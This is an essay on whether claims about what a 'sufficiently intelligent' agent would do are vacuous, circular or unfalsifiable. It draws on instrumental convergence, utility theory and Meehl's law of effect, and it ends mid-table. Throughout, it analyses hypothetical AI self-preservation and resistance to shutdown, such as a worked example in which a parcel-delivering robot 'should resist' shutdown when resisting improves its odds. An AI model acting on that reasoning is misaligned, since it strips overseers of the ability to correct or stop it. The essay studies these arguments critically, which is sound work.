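# Are claims about what a "sufficiently intelligent" agent would do vacuous, circular or unfalsifiable?

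## What "a sufficiently intelligent agent would do X" says

A threshold claim is a claim that any agent at or above some level of intelligence would do X. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal or software. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on threshold claims, usually about unwelcome behavior such as resisting shutdown or accumulating resources. Critics raise three different objections to such claims: that they are vacuous, circular or unfalsifiable.

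An early and influential example is the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes "drives" that "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so being shut down is a very bad outcome by its own standards, and it will act to prevent that. Omohundro expected the robot to also break into other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful.

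The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, "as long as they possess a sufficient level of intelligence", because those means help with almost any goal.

In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) calls an AI sufficiently advanced when it is smart enough that people need to start thinking about whatever difficulty is under discussion. In his example, nobody needs to worry about an AI fighting for control of its off-switch until the AI knows that it has one and that pressing it would keep the AI from its other goals.

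Optimists make threshold claims too, such as that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become benevolent. One possible reason to expect this is an objection Bostrom considers, that sufficient intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it and that those beliefs would necessarily produce certain motivations.

These claims matter because people draw confident conclusions from them about agents that nobody has observed. For example, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes the objection that AI poses no great danger because people could shut down a malfunctioning system, and the reply that shutting it down may be hard because self-preservation serves so many goals. That reply supports wider concern about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects), and Thorstad notes that this concern drives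 research funding, open letters and legislation.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by methods like today's would kill everyone once they became more powerful than humans. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They ask for a theory with evidence behind it, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

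### The parts of the claim

In its plainest form, a threshold claim is that there is a level t such that every agent a with intelligence I(a) of at least t does X. In symbols:

∃t ∀a [ I(a) ≥ t → X(a) ]

The order of the first two symbols matters. Because "there is a level" comes before "every agent", the same level has to apply to all agents. If the order were reversed, the claim would be that for each agent there is some level such that the agent does X if its intelligence is at or above that level. That is trivially true, because one can always pick a level just above the agent's actual intelligence.

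The claim is conditional, so agents below t may do X or not without contradicting it. Above t, every agent has to do X. If X is resisting shutdown, an agent that resisted and an improved successor that accepted shutdown would count against a claim that set t at the first agent's level. If the claim is true for one value of t, it is true for every higher value, so raising the threshold always weakens the claim.

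Yudkowsky's remark about the off-switch gives only a necessary condition for an AI to resist being shut off, which is compatible with very advanced AIs that never resist. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* goes further and lists capabilities that would be sufficient for resistance. A threshold claim requires a sufficient condition of this kind.

**The scale, I.** Ranking agents by intelligence requires a scale. Omohundro speaks of "advanced" and "powerful" systems, Yudkowsky of capabilities, and Bostrom of intelligence, by which he roughly means the capacity for instrumental reasoning. These scales can rank the same agent differently. A mediocre planner in control of a power grid is powerful without being especially intelligent. A single number also may not be enough. Arbital allows that an AI could be powerful along various dimensions, and for that reason does not define "advanced agent"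 neatly. With several dimensions, an agent is clearly "at or above t" only if it meets or exceeds the required level on every dimension that counts.

None of the three authors gives a number for the threshold, t. "Sufficiently" is also incomplete unless we know what the intelligence must be sufficient for. Yudkowsky's entry explicitly ties the level to the difficulty under discussion. On that reading, resisting shutdown and deceiving a programmer, for example, have separate thresholds, and evidence about the first may not apply to the second.

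Much of the dispute is about X, the behaviour the agent is supposed to show. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis contains two claims joined by the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.

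An agent would not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for existential catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would be likely to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few rob banks and almost none seek control of the world.

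So the same sentence about "seeking power" can imply very different predictions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, restate Omohundro's view as a claim about what advanced systems would have *incentives* to do, which is closer to Goal Realization than to a forecast of what they will do. It can also be hard to tell when X has happened. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing something substantial about its final goals. On his analysis, the idea has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Bostrom cautions that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent means, but not which particular actions it will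 take to get them.

**The range of agents.** "Every agent" might mean every agent that exists, every agent that people are likely to build, or every possible agent. The claim that every possible agent would resist shutdown is false if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from the same paper, is right. That thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. At more or less every level, then, there would be a possible agent whose only final goal is to be switched off, and it would have no reason to resist. Bostrom does not need his claim to cover every possible agent. He speaks of a wide range of goals, and his argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future.

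Omohundro's "any design" covers different kinds of system, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, but does not by itself cover every goal such systems might have. A claim about the agents people are likely to build also depends on facts such as what developers train for and what customers will pay for. Two people can accept the same reasoning about possible minds and still disagree about those facts.

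### "Would", "would tend to" and "would probably"

The formula above is the strict form. A single agent at or above t that does not do X refutes it, provided everyone agrees where t is. Omohundro's "will appear" reads this way, as does the abstract of Bostrom's paper, where suitably intelligent agents "will pursue" similar intermediate goals.

In the tendency form, the claim is that every agent at or above t tends toward X, though something else may override that tendency. Similarly, heavy smoking tends to damage the lungs, and one smoker with healthy lungs does not disprove that. Omohundro describes his "drives" as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". A single peaceful robot is therefore not a counterexample unless someone shows that nothing was counteracting its tendency.

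The probabilistic form puts a number, or at least a rough quantity, on how often X occurs:

P( X(a) | I(a) ≥ t ) ≥ p

In words, an agent at or above the threshold t does X with probability at least p. A single exception does not refute this either, but several in a row are evidence against it. If p were 0.9, the chance that three independently drawn agents would all fail to do X would be at most one in a thousand. The claim must also specify the population from which agents are drawn, because p could be quite different for agents with goals sampled from all conceivable goals than for agents built by commercial laboratories, even with the same t.

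Writers move between these forms, sometimes within a page. Bostrom's abstract uses "will pursue". The body of his paper introduces the convergent goals as ones that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue, but the formal statement directly below uses "many". Omohundro's abstract refers to systems "of any design", while his talk refers to "almost every" system. These differences matter because a single exception refutes a claim about "any" agent but barely weakens one about "many".

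Bostrom also makes a claim that doesn't depend on a threshold of intelligence. He writes that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental values it faces. If recognition leads to action, X should become more common as intelligence rises, and one could look for that trend among existing agents.

### What the three charges mean

Philosophers call a sentence analytic when it is true because of what its words mean, and synthetic when meanings alone do not settle whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts "Pediatricians are doctors", which nobody needs a survey to confirm, with "Pediatricians are rich". One test, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, is to replace a word with its definition and see whether the result is a truth of logic. "Pediatricians are doctors"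 becomes "Doctors who specialize in children are doctors", which is true whatever the world is like. One can apply the same test to "sufficiently intelligent" if somebody defines it. W. V. O. Quine and others have doubted that the distinction is real, but the charge against threshold claims depends only on the clear cases.

A claim is vacuous when it has no factual content, either because it is analytic or because nothing satisfies its condition. In a room with no phones, "All the phones in this room are switched off" is true, and so is "All the phones in this room are switched on". Threshold claims can be vacuous in the same way. If no agent ever reaches t, it is true both that every agent at or above t seeks power and that every such agent refuses it, and neither statement helps someone who wants to know what machines will do. To have the intended kind of content, a threshold claim must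 be combined with the claim that some agent does or could reach t.

Whether a claim is circular depends on how people apply it. If someone says "Good drivers don't cause accidents" but can only identify good drivers by checking who has caused an accident, no accident can count against the claim, because anyone who causes one is no longer considered a good driver. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do X is circular in the same way if people use X itself to decide whether an agent is sufficiently intelligent. The claim about drivers could be tested by grading drivers on a road test and only then looking up their accidents.

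A claim is falsifiable when some possible finite set of observations would contradict it. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable because one white raven would contradict it. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, observes that someone testing the theory that all swans are white should ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen a swan of another colour. Until he answers, even hundreds of thousands of white swans count for little.

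These charges are distinct. In particular, a claim that no observation could refute need not be true by definition, and Watkins's paper is largely an argument for this point. His main example is "Every substance has a solvent". No experiment could refute it, because a substance that has resisted every liquid tried so far may dissolve in the next one. But it is not true by definition, because it contradicts the factual hypothesis "Gold is insoluble", and a definitional truth could not contradict a factual hypothesis. Watkins says an omniscient mind would know whether such statements are true or false.

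He illustrates the point with an everyday claim, "Everybody has a soul-mate". A person who has searched for years without success has not refuted it, since the soul-mate may be somewhere else. "Everybody has a mother" looks similar, but specifying the relation (a mother is the person to whom one was joined by an umbilical cord) gives directions for finding her, and someone who had started life in a test-tube would be a counterexample. The soul-mate claim gives no such directions, so it is unfalsifiable, though it might still be false.

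The other charges can also apply separately. The sentence about phones is vacuous when the room is empty, but it is falsifiable, because a phone that was on would have contradicted it. Calling the driver good because of a clean record is circular reasoning, but the claim that the driver is good is not analytic, and a road test could refute it. No observation can contradict an analytic claim, so a critic who proves that a threshold claim is true by definition also proves that it is unfalsifiable. An unfalsifiable claim, however, need not be true by definition, as the solvent example shows.

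A defence against one charge may therefore not answer another. Suppose someone defines intelligence without reference to survival or shutdown, and shows that "a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist shutdown" does not follow from the definition. This answers the charge that the sentence is analytic, but it does not answer the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no prediction that could turn out wrong before the dangerous systems arrive.

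## Claims made true by the definition of intelligence

Depending on how "intelligent" is defined, a claim about what a sufficiently intelligent agent would do can be analytic, or true by definition, like "Pediatricians are doctors". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. One such claim is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would keep itself switched on if that helped it reach its goal. Under Bostrom's definition, it means that an agent sufficiently skilled at choosing means to its goals would choose to stay on if staying on were a means to its goal, which we can confirm without experimenting on a machine.

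The claim is almost true by definition, but not quite. An agent can have a skill without using it, like a locksmith who never breaks into houses. A means can also be useful without being the best one available, which was Thorstad's point about robbing banks. And Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain, so it might reason badly about its own off-switch. The conclusion follows with certainty only if we define a sufficiently intelligent agent as one that always takes whichever action best serves its goals, and also assume that staying on is that action. Few real agents, if any, meet that definition.

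The same definition doesn't support the optimistic claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would become benevolent. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still plan impeccably and therefore be very intelligent. Similarly, he says that even if any fully rational agent would understand moral facts and act on them, an agent could be excellent at instrumental reasoning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. Someone who defined intelligence to include moral wisdom could just as easily make the optimistic claim true by definition.

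### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt to express this kind of definition mathematically. They reviewed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and summarized them as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

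An agent's intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, represented as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments (ones whose probabilities a computer program could work out) in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
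- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it when run on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth.
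- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards for all the environments in E, and Υ is the total.

No one can compute this score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter say that one can only approximate it.

If this is what "intelligent" means, it is trivially true that a sufficiently intelligent agent collects a lot of reward on a weighted average across environments, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it succeeds in any particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note, so an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes" by the thirteenth. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

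A high score also doesn't determine what an agent does in one complicated situation, such as a laboratory where engineers are about to switch off a particular machine. Because total reward never exceeds 1, an environment with a 1,000-bit program can add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. An agent could fail there completely with almost no effect on its score.

The formula also leaves open whether intelligent agents generally resist shutdown. In some environments in E, an agent that lets itself be switched off misses later reward, while in others the agent is rewarded for pressing the off-switch. Whether resisting shutdown scores better overall depends on the weights.

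The threshold claim that sufficiently intelligent agents act as if they wanted reward does become nearly trivial when Υ is the measure of intelligence. An agent that cared only about counting grains of sand and ignored its rewards would score badly, however well it planned. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent, is therefore hard to maintain on this measure. Anyone who uses both Υ and the thesis has to say which measure of intelligence each claim refers to.

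### How much depends on the weights

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

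Even if one accepts Occam's razor, what counts as simple depends on the reference machine, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. This matters little for measuring complexity, because changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that intelligence scores are not similarly stable.

Suppose an agent's first action is either to allow a shutdown or to block it, and one environment gives the maximum reward forever to agents that allow it and nothing to agents that block it. Leike and Hutter show that a legitimate set of weights can give an environment like this a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all the others. Every agent that allows the shutdown then scores above 0.999, and every agent that blocks it scores below 0.001. If "sufficiently intelligent" means scoring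 above 0.5, it is mathematically true that every sufficiently intelligent agent allows the shutdown. If the heavily weighted environment instead rewards blocking the shutdown, it is mathematically true that every sufficiently intelligent agent blocks it.

For any computable policy, including one of doing nothing, some choice of weights puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Conversely, AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score under a given choice of weights, can score close to the minimum under another.

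Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and a defender of the measure could try to rule them out on that ground, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require that the new machine be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short extra program. That would not exclude a version of the trick that leaves the ordinary environments a weight of about 1/1,000, because the program then needs only 10 bits. One could also require that the ordinary machine be able to imitate the new one with a short program, but then the choice of "ordinary" machine would need a justification.

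Leike and Hutter also considered a standard that uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Any rival that supposedly beats a given policy must at some point choose a different action. Some computable environment leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other, so the rival does worse there. If "sufficiently intelligent" meant "Pareto optimal", every agent would qualify, and a claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents do X would be true only if every agent did X.

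These results show that a proof about "the most intelligent agent" may depend heavily on which environments the author expected the agent to face, but they do not show that intelligence is an empty notion. Once somebody has fixed a reasonable machine, whether an agent scores well is a fact about that agent, and tests of intelligence that are independent of X can avoid the problem in other ways.

### Every agent maximizes some utility function

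Many threshold claims describe a sufficiently intelligent agent as one that would maximize expected utility, rather than defining intelligence by reward. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action. Writers often go on to argue that such an agent would pursue goals relentlessly and resist shutdown.

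The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed this step in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens, not just on how things end up.

A hypothetical robot always twitches. It acts for two turns, and on each turn it could twitch (T) or stay still (S), so there are four possible histories: TT, TS, ST and SS. We can give each history one point for each twitch.

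| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| TT | 2 |
| TS | 1 |
| ST | 1 |
| SS | 0 |

The robot's actual history, TT, has the highest utility, so the robot is a perfect utility maximizer. If its battery dies and it stays still on the second turn, one can instead choose a function that gives TS the most points. The same method works for any agent, because one can choose a function that awards a point for each thing the agent actually does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about coherence, since for any history of behaviour there could be a utility function that ranks it above all others.

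The claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would maximize some utility function is therefore true, but only because everything maximizes some utility function. It does not distinguish a superintelligence from a twitching robot, and it gives no reason to expect either to resist shutdown.

The claim regains content if only some utility functions are allowed. Suppose utility can depend only on the final state of the world, including the charge left in the robot's battery, and that more charge is always better, all else being equal. Twitching uses up charge and changes nothing else, so the robot would have done better by staying still. Someone watching it could therefore tell that it does not maximize any permitted function.

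This restriction rules out many ordinary goals, because they depend on the past. Whether someone has kept a promise, for example, depends on what they promised as well as on how the world looks afterwards. The restriction alone also doesn't imply the usual conclusions about shutdown, because an agent that wants to end up switched off still satisfies it. Requiring utility functions to be simple doesn't help much either, because "one point per twitch" is a very simple goal.

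More importantly, the restriction is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and nothing in the mathematics of expected utility supports it. Defenders of the original argument reply that training will make the assumption true. They argue that developers reward AI systems for results, so a system that preferred to go in circles would do badly in training and lose that preference. This seems like the right kind of argument to me, and Shah accepts that there may be good reasons of this kind to expect goal-directed AI.

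 His objection is that they are reasons about how people build agents, and do not follow from the theorems.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The force she defends is a tendency, and researchers can study real systems to see whether it exists and how strong it is, for example by measuring how coherent language models are.

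### Thornley's objection

Shah accepted for the sake of argument that advanced agents would look like utility maximizers. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved even this. LessWrong's index of essays on the debate, *Coherence Arguments*, lists both essays.

Thornley disputes the claim that certain theorems show an agent must either act as an expected utility maximizer or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. He examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them establishes this. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated strategies. Another, the complete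 class theorem, does concern them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy two of the axioms.

Thornley doubts the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone can have a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg, but for many people it wouldn't. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps does not maximize expected utility.

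The usual argument that gaps are a defect is a "money pump". The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between that and the album, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again. It then has only the egg, which it likes less than the egg and a dollar.

Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as it knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan ahead. So an agent could be intelligent enough to avoid every such trap without being an expected utility maximizer.

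Some critics reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term covers any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, you have that kind of consistency". Thornley can accept this looser definition, because the theorems that meet it do not support the conclusion about advanced agents. Critics also reply that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so a trader can always lead it through the cycle of trades. But an agent with no preference about a swap need not accept it, and the rule specifies when to refuse.

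A better reply is that an agent following the rule may come to look as though its preferences were complete, because after enough choices its memory of them constrains later ones. This makes Thornley's point less important in practice for an agent that has already faced most of the choices that matter. But it does not restore the theorem, and gaps in an agent's preferences could matter a great deal for shutdown, since Thornley hopes to use them to design useful agents that will not resist it.

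### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

An argument can also go wrong by using one definition of intelligence in one premise and a different one in the next. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring this charge against what they consider the standard argument for existential risk from AI. They state it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
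2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means different things in them, which would make the argument invalid. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the range of abilities humans have, but more of it, and in premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal.

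Müller and Cannon argue that premise 2 is doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A person brought up to care only about paperclips, for example, might well reconsider. Something that far exceeded humans in almost every domain should be able to do the same.

Premise 1 is doubtful if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs that play chess and Go far better than any human are already superintelligent in this sense, and they pose no existential risk, because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason why a system that can think of these things could not also think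 that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think about ethics. But when it considers replacing its goal of making paperclips with, say, preserving ecosystems, it needs a standard for comparing the two, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal will usually produce more of them. It would have a reason to change its goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy all its paperclips unless it did.

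This answers the complaint about an arbitrary line. The machine can have any thought that a human can have, but a thought affects what it does only if the thought bears on its goal. Häggström's answer works only if the machine has a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, and that condition again risks being true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not come to see that another goal was better. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips. By that reasoning, no change of mind could count as an agent abandoning its final goal. Häggström acknowledges "a bit of circularity" in this, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

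He also says that Müller and Cannon's hopes would be realized only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it compelled the agent to act on it. He is sceptical but does not rule this out. Even if all three conditions held, humans might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour their survival.

So the charge of equivocation does not defeat the argument, because someone can state it with a single meaning of "intelligence". Premise 1 then has to be about machines with very broad instrumental ability and stable goals, and its truth depends on what people build. Premise 2 supports the conclusion less than it may appear to. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that people slide from the thesis that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible in theory to a much stronger view about how likely hostile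 AI is. Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, and he notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal.

### What an analytic claim is good for

The best defence of a threshold claim that turns out to be analytic is that analytic claims can be useful. Pythagoras's theorem follows from the axioms of geometry and contains no information about any particular field. But a surveyor who has measured two sides of a field that meet at a right angle can use it to calculate the distance between the far ends of those sides. The theorem can also surprise people, because they do not automatically see everything that follows from what they already accept. Omohundro's chess robot similarly surprised many readers, who had not noticed that a harmless goal could give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off.

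Deriving a conclusion about real machines from an analytic claim also requires factual premises, and the argument is only as strong as those premises. The argument about shutdown, for example, divides as follows.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that always takes the action that best serves its goals will resist shutdown whenever resisting is that action. | Analytic | Nothing |
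| Developers will build agents that come close to always taking such actions. | Synthetic | Very capable agents that often act against their goals or have no stable goals |
| Those agents will have goals that extend beyond the time when people try to shut them down. | Synthetic | Agents that care only about the current task, or about obeying instructions |
| When people try to shut them down, resisting will serve those goals better than complying. | Synthetic | Cases in which resistance would probably fail, or a replacement would do the job as well |

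The last premise can fail even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a robot wants only that somebody deliver a parcel. If it complies with a shutdown, a replacement has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel. If it resists, it has a 60% chance of getting away and delivering the parcel itself, and otherwise nobody will deliver it. The robot should comply, but if the replacement had only a 50% chance, the robot should resist. The analytic premise is true in both cases.

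Showing that the first row is true by definition therefore neither refutes the argument nor establishes its conclusion. The optimist's argument also combines an analytic claim with a synthetic one. The analytic claim is that an agent that knows what is right and always does what it knows to be right will do what is right. The synthetic claim is that developers will build machines like that, or that machines will become like that as they grow more capable. Optimists need evidence for this second claim, just as pessimists need evidence for the last three rows of the table.

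## Circular reasoning and independent measures of intelligence

Suppose someone expects sufficiently intelligent agents to resist shutdown, and when an AI lets its operators switch it off, this person says the AI wasn't intelligent enough. Critics often call this reply circular, but people use that word for three different things, not all of them mistakes.

A definition is circular if it explains a term by using the same term, either directly or through other terms. If "sufficiently intelligent" meant "able to foresee what a sufficiently intelligent agent would foresee", the definition wouldn't help anyone decide which agents qualify. An argument is circular if it assumes its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that advanced AIs will resist shutdown because they will have a drive to survive, and then cite the predicted resistance as evidence of the drive.

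The reply about the AI that accepted shutdown is instead a conclusion drawn after the fact, and its logic is valid. If every agent at or above some level of intelligence resists shutdown and this agent didn't, then this agent is below that level. Similarly, if a drug always brings down a certain fever and a patient still has the fever, a doctor may conclude that the patient didn't take the drug. But the doctor can also test the patient's blood, and if the drug is there, then it doesn't always work. The conclusion about the AI becomes circular, like the claim about good drivers, when the speaker accepts no evidence about the AI's intelligence except whether it resisted.

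Psychologists had much the same dispute in the first half of the twentieth century, about what makes animals learn.

### Meehl and the law of effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds roughly that animals come to repeat behaviour that has satisfying results. Later psychologists called whatever has this effect a reinforcer, and defined it as a stimulus that strengthens the response it follows, meaning that the animal then makes the response more often or more readily. But under that definition, the law that reinforcers strengthen responses seems to mean only that whatever strengthens responses strengthens responses. Leo Postman, who reviewed the law's history, warned that a critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it."

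The psychologist Paul Meehl (1950) argued in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* that the law has factual content even if one identifies reinforcers by their effects. He first rejected three ways of defining reinforcers without mentioning learning. He rejected pleasure because rats can't report it and people are often unaware of their own motives. Nobody knew of a physical property that all rewarding things share, and anyone looking for one would already need another way to tell which things were rewarding. Nor could anyone specify which events in the nervous system were reinforcing.

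Meehl then imagined a Martian scientist who has never felt a need or a satisfaction watching a rat run repeatedly through a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it turns right almost every time. The Martian wonders whether something that happens after a right turn causes this, and lists what is different about turning right. The rat ends up nearer a green wall, nearer the North Pole and nearer a dynamo on the other side of the campus. It has twisted its body to the right, it is in a wooden box with knots in the wood, and it finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

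The Martian varies these one at a time. Changing any of the first five within wide limits makes no difference, but without the seeds the rat develops no preference. The seeds also work much better if the rat hasn't eaten for a while. The Martian has now established a small law, that for a hungry rat in this maze, sunflower seeds strengthen right turns. This law could have been false, and the Martian didn't need the idea of a reinforcer to discover it.

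Meehl defines a reinforcer only after this, as a stimulus that strengthens at least one learnable response. The definition doesn't imply that reinforcers exist, just as a definition of "unicorn" doesn't imply that unicorns do. The sunflower seeds are a reinforcer because they strengthened a response in the maze. The Martian can then ask whether they will also get rats to press levers, pull chains and roll marbles. They do, but this didn't follow from the definition.

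Meehl gave the name "Weak Law of Effect" to the claim that any stimulus that reinforces one response will reinforce every other response the animal can learn. To disprove it, one would have to find a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn.

The word "learnable" could have made the argument circular again. If seeds failed to strengthen lever pressing, a defender could say that rats must be unable to learn to press levers. Meehl prevented this by defining a learnable response as one that some kind of experience can strengthen, and testing for that separately. He allowed some exceptions, but in those cases the experimenter can identify a stronger response that interferes. For example, cats can learn to carry things, but hardly anyone could train a famished cat to carry raw liver to a box across the room, because the cat would eat the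 liver.

Meehl's Strong Law of Effect goes further and claims that all learning involves a reinforcer of this general kind. Meehl called it a "rash inductive leap" and didn't say that it was true. An animal that learned something without such a reinforcer would disprove it. When a rat seems to learn without any reward, defenders of the law often suggest that some neutral stimulus had become rewarding because it had earlier accompanied food. Meehl saw no harm in this as long as they could check it independently, for example by looking into the rat's history.

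He also admitted that the strong law was hard to refute as it stood. In a well-known experiment, rats that had explored a maze without food made far fewer errors once food appeared at the end, which suggested that they had been learning without a reward. But the large improvement did come after a reinforcer, as the law requires. Because the law didn't specify how much reinforcement produces how much learning, or how quickly, a determined defender could always add an assumption that made the results fit. A claim can therefore be hard to test even if it isn't circular.

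Later work challenged the weak law. In the early 1960s the psychologist David Premack found that thirsty rats would run to get a drink, and that rats with plenty of water but little chance to run would drink in order to run. He concluded that an activity reinforces only activities the animal is currently less inclined to do. If so, a reinforcer can work for some learnable responses and fail for others, which is what Meehl said would disprove the weak law. That would also count against the claim that the law was empty, because an empty law could not be disproved.

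Other critics agreed with Meehl that the law isn't circular but thought he had given the wrong reason. They argued that whether a reinforcer works across many situations has no bearing on circularity, and is only one of several good grounds for using the law to explain a case of learning. They seem to be right, because even the modest prediction that sunflower seeds will make a second rat turn right in the same maze could fail. To avoid circularity, one only needs to use one observation to classify the stimulus as a reinforcer and then predict a different observation.

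### The same method for intelligence

Someone who makes a threshold claim can do what the Martian did.

| Meehl's rats | Intelligent agents |
|---|---|
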